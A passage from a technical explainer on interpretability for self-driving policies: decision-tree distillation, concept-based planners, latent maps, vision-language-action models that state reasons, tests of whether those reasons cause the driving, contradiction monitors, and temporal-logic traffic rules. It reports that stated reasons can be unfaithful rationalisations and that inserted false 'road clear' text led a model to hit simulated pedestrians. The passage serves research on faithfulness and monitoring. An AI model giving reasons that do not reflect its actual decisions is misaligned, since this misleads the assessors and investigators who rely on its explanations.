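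The original network did not lose in that case, so the distillation introduced the fault. A proof about the tree therefore applies only to a car that drives with the tree, because the tree is then the policy. If the car still drives with the network and the tree only describes it, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and needs the same checks as any other.

Proofs were also much faster for trees than for neural networks. For the full Atari version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. On a neural network trained for the comparison, a leading tool for such networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of those states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

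They could not prove that the tree wins at Atari Pong because they lacked the necessary equations for how the game behaves. Engineers have good equations for a braking car but not for a pedestrian deciding whether to cross. For the late-braking car, a developer could prove that the tree always brakes when the object list contains a person within 24 m of the line. The proof would not cover perception, which determines whether the person gets onto the list.

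### How large a readable tree can be

The Atari experiment also measured how many nodes a tree needs to reach a given score, where 21 is perfect.

| Score in Atari Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees are much smaller, but gaining the last point of performance still makes them six times larger. For a harder control task, making a simulated robot run, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and earned about 4% less reward than its teacher. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires.

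A person can follow a single decision through a tree of 769 nodes, since it passes through at most 16 questions, but understanding the whole policy is much harder. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this distinction about VIPER, whose deep trees always yield the rules behind an action but are too large for people to work through. The single path might satisfy a crash investigator, but a safety assessor who wants to know where else the car would brake late needs to understand the rest of the tree too.

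### A gear-shifting policy in 30 entries

Car engineers already use look-up tables to control engines and gearboxes, and a small tree can be turned into one. Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, did this for the gear shifts of a simulated automatic car. The team, which included engineers from Bosch, first used RL to train neural policies to follow a set speed profile while saving fuel. The policies' inputs were road speed, engine speed and accelerator pedal position. The team then sampled each policy at 100 values of each input, a million combinations, and fitted trees of different depths to the results.

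Each question in a tree compares one input with a threshold, and these thresholds become the borders between the table's entries. If input i has Nᵢ thresholds, the number of entries is the product of (Nᵢ + 1) over all inputs. A tree three questions deep had two thresholds for road speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. The team compared this tree with its teacher and with a conventional controller tuned for fuel economy. The test allows ten faults, where a fault is a departure from the speed profile beyond the official tolerance.

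| Controller | Miles per gallon | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy | 46.50 | 8 |
| Table with 30 entries | 40.88 | 0 |
| Conventional controller | 38.76 | 8 |

The table kept only about a quarter of RL's fuel saving over the conventional controller, though it followed the speed profile more closely than either. Across 34 neural policies, trees reliably matched their teachers at a depth of about nine. Small trees also did worse on driving cycles that the policies had not trained on.

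Reading the table exposed an error. At high road speed and light pedal pressure, every entry was eighth gear except the one for the highest engine speeds, which was fifth. The neural policy stayed in eighth gear there, so distillation had introduced this error too. Laflamme and colleagues note that an engineer could change the entry by hand and test the result. The policies also changed gear far more often than the conventional controller, because the reward left out comfort. Frequent shifting is harder to notice in a table because it only appears when the car moves back and forth between entries.

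The method does not scale easily to street driving. With ten inputs, three thresholds per input would give a table of about a million entries, and 100 sample values per input would give 10²⁰ combinations. The tree would stay smaller than the table, but the inputs would still have to be quantities a person understands, such as the distance to a pedestrian.

### Training the tree directly

Distillation errors disappear if RL trains the tree itself. The obstacle is that a yes-or-no question changes its answer abruptly, while standard training needs an output that changes smoothly. One solution replaces each question with a soft one:

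y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w holds their weights, b is the threshold and y is the probability of answering yes. A larger α makes the change from no to yes more abrupt. Earlier methods trained a soft tree and then hardened it, keeping only the most heavily weighted input in each question. The resulting policy differed from the trained one and was often worse.

In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) instead harden the tree at every step of training, so it is rewarded in the same form in which it drives. Each path through the tree ends in a short formula that uses a few inputs and can set the acceleration or steering smoothly. They tested the trees on six tasks, four of them simulated driving scenarios, and demonstrated one tree on 14 small robot cars. In the driving scenarios, the trees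 matched the other methods or beat them by up to 33%, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the neural networks. Like VIPER's trees, these trees work from a list of measured features, which another system has to extract from the camera images.

### A driver that draws a map

An end-to-end model has no such list, but designers can train it to produce something similar. In *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020) built a driving model whose inputs are a small camera image and a lidar image with the route drawn on it, about 24,600 numbers in total. The model compresses these into a latent state, a set of 288 numbers that summarises the current situation and the moments before it.

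Several networks share this latent state z. One predicts how z will change after each action, and others reconstruct the sensor images from z, which forces it to retain the information in them. Another decodes z into a bird's-eye map of 64 × 64 pixels showing the road, the lane markings, the route, the car itself and boxes around other road users. The simulator supplies the correct map during training, but on the road the system would have to produce the map from sensor data alone. The policy uses z to choose steering and acceleration.

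The system was trained and tested in the CARLA simulator, in a virtual town with 100 other vehicles. It earned far more reward than four standard RL methods, which hardly learned to drive. A version trained without the map also beat all four, so most of the advantage seems to come from the latent state rather than from making it readable.

Over 10,000 frames, the decoded maps differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.032 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. This average is a poor measure of how well the maps show pedestrians. If a person covers 4 of a map's 4,096 pixels, omitting that person adds at most 0.001 to the map's average error.

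The maps were more informative about particular crashes. In one, the car hit a vehicle at a junction, but the decoded map showed no vehicle there. In another, a vehicle was partly in the car's lane, but the map showed it entirely in its own lane. Chen and colleagues suggest that this error occurred because vehicles were rarely out of their lanes during training.

The map still does not reveal the decision rule, because the policy does not take the map as input. Both the map and the action are calculated from z. If the late-braking car had such a map and it showed the standing pedestrian at 30 m, z would have contained that information, but the policy could have given it no weight. If the pedestrian was missing from the map, z might have lacked the information, or the decoder might have failed to extract it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains how the model represents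 its surroundings but gives no insight into how it decides.

A developer could test the connection by adjusting z until the pedestrian disappears from the map, then checking whether the action changes. A stricter design would give the policy only the map. Chen and colleagues trained one version this way, using a correct map from the simulator. Such a policy could not respond to anything missing from the map, but a developer still could not see how its network weighed the objects on the map.

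### Driving through named concepts

A concept-based planner narrows the interface further, to a short list of scores for situations that have names, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". Developers commonly train one network to calculate these scores from the scene, using labelled examples, and a later stage to choose the manoeuvre from the scores. The training minimises

L = L_driving + λ L_concept

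where the first term measures driving errors, the second measures wrong concept scores, and λ sets how much the concepts count. If the later stage receives only the scores, every decision has to pass through them.

In September 2026, the robotaxi developer Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in *Nature* that they had run a system of this type, the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), on a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier version. CW-Net adds concepts to an existing neural planner. According to *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), by a Motional engineer who helped lead the research, the final decision stage acts only on these concepts, so the explanations are "causally faithful". A display shows the driver which concepts are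 active.

The display can correctly show that a "stopped vehicle" score made the car brake, but it can't show why the network produced that score.

### What happened on the road

The car ran an experimental planner with known weaknesses, and a trained safety driver sat behind the wheel. In one event Tomov describes, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped, which ruled the cone out. They got a better hypothesis from the display, which showed "approaching stopped vehicle" when there was no such vehicle. To confirm it, the team could set the score behind that message to zero and check whether the car drove on.

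In another event, the car stopped correctly for a cyclist, but CW-Net indicated that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that a backup safety system had braked. Without the explanation, anyone watching the car would have concluded that the planner could handle cyclists.

MIT's announcement, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026), mentions that the car drove on a private track, while Tomov also mentions public roads around Las Vegas.

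Zewe reports that the explanations helped safety drivers predict the car's behaviour more accurately and that a larger simulation study with non-experts had similar results. The events with the cone and the cyclist illustrate how explanations can help but do not measure the effect. Someone can rule out the cone as the reason the car stopped and still be unable to predict where it will stop next. A direct test is to have people predict the model's decisions in new scenes, as in the OCTET experiment.

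Tomov writes that CW-Net's driving ability differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%. Zewe writes that CW-Net does not alter the car's driving performance.

### When a concept does not match its name

A wrong concept score can still be faithful, as the phantom stopped vehicle shows, but errors make a display hard to use, particularly for rare situations. Suppose a cyclist is nearby in 100 of 10,000 frames. If the system detects 90 of them and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other frames, it is right in about 95% of all frames, but it raises 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its "close to cyclist" messages are true. A developer should report how many messages are true and how many cyclists the system misses, separately for day, night and other conditions in the ODD.

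A concept can also depend on the wrong cue. If most cyclists in the labelled data were in cycle lanes, the score may respond to the lane markings. The developer can test for this with an empty cycle lane and with a cyclist on an ordinary road.

Leakage is harder to notice. A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and training can make small differences in that number encode information unrelated to the concept's name. Suppose the late-braking car has a concept called "person near crossing", which scores 0.90 for a walking person and 0.80 for a standing one, and the later stage brakes only above 0.85. The display correctly shows "person near crossing" in both cases, but the braking decision depends on whether the person is moving. A low weight λ on the concept term makes leakage more likely, because training can then shift the scores towards whatever helps the driving.

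One test for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1 and run the planner again. If the car then drives much worse, the planner was relying on the exact values. That doesn't prove leakage, since a score of 0.6 may reflect real uncertainty about whether a person is there.

A more specific test uses only scenes in which a person is near the crossing. The developer trains a simple model to tell walking people from standing ones using the concept scores alone. If the model succeeds on new scenes, the scores contain information about movement. The developer can then give the planner the walking person's score in a scene with a standing person. If the car now brakes in time, the planner was using the leaked information.

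A list of concepts may also be incomplete. If no concept covers a child running between parked cars, a planner limited to the list can respond only through some other concept, and the display will show a misleading reason.

### Should cars use only interpretable policies?

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published the best-known case against explaining opaque models. Rudin argued that a separate explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself. Rudin concluded that developers should instead build models that people can read when the decisions are high-stakes. Rudin also disputed the common assumption that such models are less accurate. For example, a few rules about age and criminal record predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as a widely used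 commercial score. One of Rudin's proposals would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

Paleja and colleagues apply this argument to driving, pointing out that an explanation of a single decision may not hold in other situations, while an assessor can check a tree across all its inputs. Developers of end-to-end models doubt that people can specify the right structure in advance. Chen and colleagues, for instance, argue that hand-designed features tend to make cars overcautious and need reworking for each new situation. The measured results come from very different tasks, so they do not settle the question.

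| Readable design | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER, Atari Pong, 769 nodes | Its neural teacher | Same perfect score |
| VIPER, running robot, 9,757 nodes | Its neural teacher | About 4% less reward |
| Gear-shift table, 30 entries | Its neural teacher | 12% fewer miles per gallon, but no faults |
| Trees trained directly, simulated driving | Other RL methods | Equal, or up to 33% better |
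| CW-Net | Leading planners | Less than 1% difference |

Rudin's position is well supported where the inputs are few and already have a clear meaning, such as age in re-arrest prediction or the three sensor readings used to choose a gear. A car in a city has to interpret street scenes from camera images, which none of the trees in the table had to do. CW-Net comes closest to real driving, but it still uses a neural network to calculate its concepts, so its small loss is not evidence that a fully readable car would drive as well.

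A developer also does not have to make the whole car readable, and could keep neural perception while using a readable policy for a decision with few relevant inputs, such as when to slow for a crossing. A decision tree and a network could both learn this decision from the same object list, and the developer could test them on the same scenes, including both standing and walking pedestrians. If the tree yields as reliably as the network, the developer has little reason to keep the network for that decision. If the tree yields late in 5 more scenes per 1,000 than the network, the developer can weigh those late yields against the faults that only reading the policy would reveal.

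## Driving models that state their reasons in language

Some driving models now generate a sentence with every trajectory, such as "slowing for the pedestrian beside the van". Most people would find this easier to follow than a decision tree or a list of concept scores, but an assessor has to find out whether the sentence describes a cause of the manoeuvre or merely accompanies it.

### Explanations from people who were not driving

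Much of the research on written driving explanations goes back to *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018), which introduced BDD-X, a dataset of 6,984 dashcam videos with about 26,000 labelled actions. Online workers watched recordings of human driving, imagined they were driving instructors, and entered what the driver did and why in separate boxes. According to *X-Blocks* (2026), BDD-X has become a benchmark for explainable driving.

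The workers could only infer the drivers' reasons, so the labels are rationalisations made after the fact, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) uses the SAX dataset, in which drivers in London commented aloud as they drove, but the dataset covers only 9.5 hours. Even a driver's own commentary explains only that driver's decisions, and a network trained on the same driving may respond to something else.

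Kim and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the internal state of the network that controls the car, from rationalisations, which need not. In their system, one network, the controller, predicted acceleration and changes of course, and a second wrote the explanation. For introspective explanations, the second network either reused the controller's attention map or was penalised during training when its own map differed. For rationalisations, its attention was not tied to the controller's. In one scene, the controller's attention fell on a slow car ahead. The introspective explanations mentioned that car, while the rationalisation gave a right turn as the reason for the manoeuvre.

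Human judges then rated explanations for 250 video intervals. A majority of judges accepted 66.0% of the explanations from the version with the penalty, 62.4% from the version with the shared map and 64.0% of the rationalisations. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. How convincing an explanation sounded was therefore almost no guide to whether it was linked to the controller.

### One model for the sentence and the trajectory

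A vision-language-action (VLA) model combines both jobs in one system, which takes in camera images and generates text and driving actions. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a detailed example. A language model processes the images and the car's recent motion, then generates a short reason word by word. A second network, the trajectory decoder, starts from random numbers and refines them into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, enough for 6.4 seconds of driving. The overall process is

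p(z, a | o) = p(z | o) × p(a | z, o)

where o is the sensor input, z is the sentence and a is the trajectory. The decoder receives information from both the sentence and the images. The sentence can therefore influence the trajectory, but the decoder could also plan from the images alone.

LINGO-2, from the British developer Wayve, also produces both commentary and a trajectory (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026, *Drive the Thoughts*). ORION, which the Chinese company Xiaomi has released, is easier for outsiders to test. It answers questions about the scene, the objects in it and the right manoeuvre, then passes its planner a compressed internal summary instead of the text of its answers.

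Nvidia has used Alpamayo-R1 to drive a test car through city streets without human intervention. But the experiments below used research models on recorded or simulated scenes, so their results may not carry over to cars in commercial service. In a car with two complete driving stacks, like the Nvidia design described earlier, the arbiter might also select the trajectory from the stack that doesn't contain the reasoning model, in which case the model's stated reason would explain a manoeuvre that the car did not perform.

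### How Nvidia labelled the reasons

Nvidia found that earlier datasets often contained vague reasons, such as a need to be cautious, or cited events that happened after the decision. Its own procedure splits each recording at the moment of decision, usually about half a second before the driver changed what the car was doing. The labeller then works in three steps:

1. From the 2 seconds before that moment, list what might matter, such as a red light or a person at a crossing.
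2. From the 6 seconds after it, identify what the driver did, using a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering.
3. Write a sentence that links the decision to the listed items that led to it.

The dataset has 700,000 video segments. AI models such as GPT-5 did most of the labelling, and Nvidia considers it essential that people verify about a tenth of the data.

Splitting the recording prevents labellers from citing a cause that appeared too late, but it cannot reveal why the driver acted. As with BDD-X, an outsider infers the reason, and the outsider is now often another AI model. Suppose a driver coasted past a standing pedestrian without noticing them. Unless the labeller rejected the clip as unsafe, they might write that the pedestrian was waiting for the car to pass, since the procedure has a category for people to whom the driver rightly does not yield. A model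 trained on this clip would learn both to coast and to justify it with a reason the driver never had.

### Rewarding agreement between words and driving

Nvidia first trained the model to imitate the labelled sentences and the recorded trajectories, then refined it with reinforcement learning. For one reward, another AI model compared each generated sentence with the labelled one and scored it from 0 to 5. For a second, software converted the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with the behaviour described in the sentence. This reward was 1 if both speed and steering matched, and 0 otherwise. A third reward covered the trajectory itself, including its safety.

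The table shows results for a small version of the model. The error is the average distance between the planned trajectory and the human driver's.

| Training | Sentence score (0 to 5) | Agreement | Trajectory error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for sentences | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for sentences and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
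| With rewards for sentences, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding the sentences alone improved their score, but fewer of them matched the driving. The reward for agreement corrected this, but it depends only on the manoeuvre described, not on the reason given for it. If the car slows down, "slow for the pedestrian" and "slow for the speed bump" earn the same reward for agreement.

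Nvidia also tested whether training on reasons improves driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, a model trained with reasons left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for one trained only on trajectories. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which Nvidia reports as a 25% reduction, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance.

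Training a model to state reasons can also improve how it processes images, so better driving does not prove that the car acts on the reasons it states. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a faster model may keep the gains from this training without keeping its reasoning faithful. Developers have a motive to make faster models, because generating the sentence takes 70 of Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds per decision, and the late-braking car travels 0.84 m in that time.

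### Why agreement does not prove causation

Two cars could each produce sentences that match their trajectories in 95 of 100 scenes, even though one plans from its sentence and the other derives its sentence and trajectory separately from the same images. If an engineer replaces "stop for the red light" with "continue, the light is green", the first car drives on and the second still stops. Testing more scenes of ordinary driving would not distinguish them, because the images and the sentence change together.

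The test is therefore whether p(a | do(z = z₁), o) differs from p(a | do(z = z₂), o), where "do" means setting the sentence to z₁ or z₂ while leaving the sensor input o unchanged. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a policy that acted only through its stated reasons would always be consistent with them. But a consistent policy may still compute its trajectory without using those reasons. Training for agreement between the sentence and the trajectory can also succeed by making the sentence describe more accurately a trajectory the model would have chosen anyway.

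Atakishiyev and colleagues class natural-language explanations as intrinsic, meaning that they are built into the driving model. Built-in explanations can still be unfaithful to how the model made its decision.

### Replacing the sentence

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) ran this kind of test in the CARLA simulator for *VLADriveBench*. They replaced each model's text and left everything else the same. As a control, they put the model's own text back through the same procedure, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

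Within 10 m of a crossing pedestrian, ORION's text and planned speed were compatible 92% of the time, compared with 47% for Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1. But the content of ORION's text had little effect on its driving. One text that ORION had generated before braking shortened the planned 3-second trajectory by an average of 0.44 m, about as much as the same words in random order (0.43 m) and less than repetitions of the word "depicts" (0.85 m).

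Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened its planned 2-second trajectory by 0.35 m, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 m. With the pedestrian text in place throughout, the car travelled 14.9 m less than normal in 5.9 seconds.

A more worrying test combined obstacles in the simulator with false text that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a stationary car every time, and without the false text it stopped for every obstacle. The Alpamayo models had not trained on CARLA's artificial images, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these effect sizes as an upper bound.

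In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on recordings of real driving. They measured how far each edit moved the planned trajectory, then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

| Model | Deleting the text | Rewriting the stated decision | Blanking the cameras |
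|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

The research models AutoVLA and ORION responded more when their text was removed than when its meaning was changed. Alpamayo 1.5 did the opposite. A false decision in its text moved its trajectory about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did, but deleting the text hardly mattered. So the text can change this model's trajectory, but the model usually seems able to plan much the same trajectory without it. The images and the text may be duplicate causes, like the two pedestrians in the masking example.

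Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly causal, whereas Manalu and colleagues describe the models' reasoning as weakly coupled to their driving. Their measurements conflict less than these descriptions suggest, because both found that the meaning of the text affects the trajectory. The effect could well be larger in a simulator whose images the model handles poorly.

Average displacement also doesn't show how often the model followed the edits. If the late-braking car fully followed a change from "keep speed" to "stop at the line", with the line 30 m ahead, the end of its 6.4-second trajectory would move by about 47 m. Fully following a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right" might move it by only a metre or two. Developers should therefore report the share of edits that the car carried out, separately for each type of manoeuvre.

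The tests also don't show whether the reward for agreement made Alpamayo 1.5 more responsive. According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference between the two models is that the released version of Alpamayo-R1 had no reinforcement learning. But Nguyen and colleagues write that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, either of which could explain the improvement.

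### Changing the scene

Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images objects that the models had named as reasons, such as a stopped truck, and had the models generate new sentences and trajectories. The new sentences no longer mentioned the missing objects, which suggests that the original sentences were based on the images. But the new trajectory did not always follow the manoeuvre described in the new sentence.

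Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 street scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 produced a sentence that responded appropriately in 16.9% of cases and a trajectory that did so in 15.4%, but both did so for the same reason in only 4.6%. In one scene with an added cyclist, the sentence stated that the car would yield, but the model steered without slowing down. The model had not been trained on generated images, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary driving.

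In an experiment cited by Yu and colleagues, Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor input. The trajectory changed 5.3 times as much when the model's stated reason changed as when the reason stayed the same. The stated reason may still have had no effect on the trajectory, because a severe disturbance could have changed both independently.

A model's driving has to be tested separately from its answers about causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about which parts of a scene affect the self-driving car, or would affect it after a change. For example, a pedestrian waiting by the road may have no effect until they step out, and a car parked on the shoulder may have none at all. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across the models, the share of correct answers was statistically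 unrelated to the accuracy of their trajectories.

### Checking for contradictions

A developer could compare each sentence with its trajectory while the car is driving. To see how useful this would be, Yu and colleagues examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulations built from real drives. They first judged the sentences without seeing the trajectories and rejected 50, of which 43 cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. They accepted only three of the eight sentences about yielding.

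Of the 100 acceptable sentences, 26 contradicted their trajectories. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. Contradictions are therefore a useful warning sign, though most were harmless. The best automatic monitor found 21 of the 26 contradictions and raised four false alarms. It was less precise at detecting unsafe driving, since it flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories but also 18 safe ones.

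Yu and colleagues also found that a monitor must account for the shape of the road. In one case the sentence was "nudge left", and the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading. But the lane curved right, and the car had moved left within it.

This casts doubt on another result from Manalu and colleagues, that Alpamayo 1.5 went in its stated direction in only 71 of 155 cases, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA. They judged direction by the side on which the trajectory ended, so bends in the road may explain many of Alpamayo's apparent contradictions, especially when the stated move was a small nudge within a lane.

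### The developers' case for written reasons

Nvidia argues in *Alpamayo-R1* that a stated reason should directly shape and improve the trajectory, as well as make the car easier to understand. It also expects reasons to help with safety checks during driving. This has some support, since Alpamayo 1.5 responds to edited text and contradictions are linked to unsafe trajectories.

Foutter and colleagues, one of whom also works for Nvidia, agree that existing rewards for consistency are too weak. They trained a model to check five links, including whether the scene supports the description and whether the trajectory carries out the stated justification. Using this checker as a reward when training a driving model raised the share of outputs that passed every check to 61%, from 43% with a reward for trajectory accuracy alone. The average trajectory error rose slightly, from 4.17 m to 4.32 m.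 On the scenes with added hazards, the new driving model gave a matching response in 7.6% of cases, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, but this difference of about two scenes is too small to establish an improvement.

Even a model that passes every check may choose its trajectory without using the reasons it states. Making the trajectory depend more on those reasons would address this, but a car that acts on its stated reasons can also crash because of a false one, as the pedestrian tests in CARLA showed.

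### A true sentence that hides a missed pedestrian

Suppose the late-braking car logs "Keep speed, since the parked van is outside our lane" at 30 m and "Stop for the pedestrian at the crossing" at 10 m. Both sentences are true and match the trajectory, so a check for contradictions finds nothing wrong. But the sensors could have detected the pedestrian 1.7 seconds earlier, and most readers would wrongly conclude that the pedestrian had suddenly appeared from behind the van.

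The first sentence does not mention the pedestrian, but this alone does not prove the system missed them. Nvidia's labels include only factors that influenced the decision, so a model trained on them may leave out a person it has detected and judged irrelevant. Omissions also seem common. In the CARLA tests, when a pedestrian was in the vehicle's lane more than 20 m away, Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned them in only about 76% of outputs.

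An analyst could repeat the earlier masking test at 30 m, this time checking the sentence as well as the trajectory. The analyst could also apply the test for leakage in concept scores to the network's internal signals, to find out whether the network had detected the pedestrian. If that test finds no trace of this pedestrian but reliably finds others, a missed detection is the likely cause.

The analyst could also insert "a pedestrian is standing at the crossing" into the sentence at 30 m. If the car then slows gently, the planner can respond to that information when the sentence includes it. This would help the developer decide what to repair, but it would not prove that the original sentence caused the coasting.

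### How much weight to give the text

The text is reliable evidence of what the model generated at a given moment if the company has logged it with the time and software version, but it needs corroboration as an account of why the car acted. Yu and colleagues examined a sample of 150 outputs, and only 74 combined an acceptable sentence with a matching trajectory. Even those might not have shown the real cause. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the proportion could be higher in everyday driving.

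For a safety case, an assessor could use the sentences to find scenes worth testing. If the model often gives "the pedestrian is waiting" as its reason for not slowing, the assessor can ask for tests in which the pedestrian steps out. Before accepting the sentences as evidence of the policy's reasons, the assessor should see results from tests that edit the sentences and the scenes. Those results should come from the software version under review, within its ODD, because results for one model, such as Alpamayo 1.5, would not support a claim about another, such as ORION.

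In court, a manufacturer might cite the sentence about the van to argue that its car had behaved reasonably. The sentence should carry little weight unless re-runs of the scene support it. The injured pedestrian might benefit more if the log entry at 30 m had been "yield to the pedestrian" while the car kept coasting. Together with images showing the person, that entry would be good evidence that the system had registered the pedestrian and failed to act. A claimant would probably need a disclosure order to obtain the log.

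An explanation requested after a crash deserves less weight than one logged at the time, because the wording of the question can influence the answer. An investigator can test for this by asking the model why the car slowed for a cyclist in a scene that contains no cyclist. If the model gives a reason anyway, its explanation of the crash may be just as unreliable.

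## Checking decisions against written traffic rules

A traffic rule can supply a reason for a manoeuvre without anyone having to interpret the car's neural network or trust the explanations it generates. For example, "The car had to slow down because a pedestrian was waiting" is a claim about the law and the scene, and anyone with the recorded speeds and positions can check whether the car complied. Once engineers have translated the rule into a formula, a computer can make this check at every moment of a drive.

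### Writing a traffic rule as a formula

Many traffic rules concern the order or duration of events, so engineers often write them in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use a version that works with measured quantities such as speed. In signal temporal logic (STL), a rule for the late-braking car could be

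G (pedestrian waiting or crossing ⟹ v ≤ √(2bd))

G ("globally") means that the rest of the formula must hold at every moment, in this case until the car reaches the stop line. The arrow means "if … then", v is the car's speed, d is its distance from the line and b is a braking rate of 6 m/s². The limit √(2bd), which follows from the stopping-distance formula, is the highest speed from which the car can still stop at the line.

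STL also assigns the formula a robustness value, which is positive if the car complied and negative if it broke the rule. For the speed condition, this value is the margin √(2bd) − v. "Always" takes the lowest value over the period, so a single violation makes the result negative. "If … then" counts as satisfied when no pedestrian is waiting; otherwise, its value is the speed margin.

| Distance to the line | Speed (m/s) | Highest permitted speed (m/s) | Margin (m/s) |
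|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 12.0 | 19.0 | +7.0 |
| 18 m | 12.0 | 14.7 | +2.7 |
| 12 m | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 10 m, where braking starts | 12.0 | 11.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 m | 6.9 | 4.9 | −2.0 |
| 0 m | 4.9 | 0 | −4.9 |

The robustness of the whole approach is therefore −4.9 m/s. The table also shows that the violation began when the car passed the 12 m point, a sixth of a second before it braked.

The size of the margin depends on how the engineer writes the rule. "The stopping distance must not exceed d" is true exactly when the speed condition is true, but its margin is in metres. This margin stays at −2 m from when the car starts to brake until it reaches the line, because the car is on course to stop 2 m past the line. Margins from differently written rules are therefore not comparable.

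The value of b matters more, because it changes what the car may do. With b = 6 m/s², a car that coasts to 12 m and then brakes hard complies, although the pedestrian might well doubt that it will stop. With 3 m/s², the developer's limit in the safety case, the same car starts violating the rule at 24 m. A lawyer would need to approve the choice of b, but might find the formula hard to read. Halder and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that people may not understand STL easily.

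### Published translations of traffic law

Researchers have translated parts of several countries' traffic law into formal logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) covers driving on dual carriageways and tests its formulas on a public dataset. It uses linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not how long they last.

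In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues expressed German motorway rules in a logic with time intervals. They collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal advice, then restated each rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it before anyone wrote a formula. Next they defined reusable conditions, such as "in the same lane", and combined them into formulas, which they evaluated on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

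The rule on following distance shows why the time intervals are useful. A car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but if another driver cuts in, the car has a set time to restore the gap. Without that exception, the car would violate the formula because of something the other driver did.

Traffic rules for city streets are harder to formalize. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German right-of-way rules partly by giving each approach to a junction a priority number. For example, a car going straight along a priority road has priority 5, and a car at a give-way sign has priority 2. But they left out crossings, pedestrians and cyclists, and assumed that the car has an unobstructed view. Their rules therefore don't cover the late-braking car, because that case involves a pedestrian and a parked van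 that obstructs the view.

*LawBreaker* (2022) translated much of China's traffic law and also covers Singapore's. It could not express some of the Chinese rules, and others were vague. For example, drivers may pass a flashing yellow light "after confirming safety", which a program can check only if someone decides what counts as confirming. LawBreaker lets users add their own conditions, such as one about pedestrians ahead, so two companies could test their cars against different versions of the same rule.

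### Ranking rules that conflict

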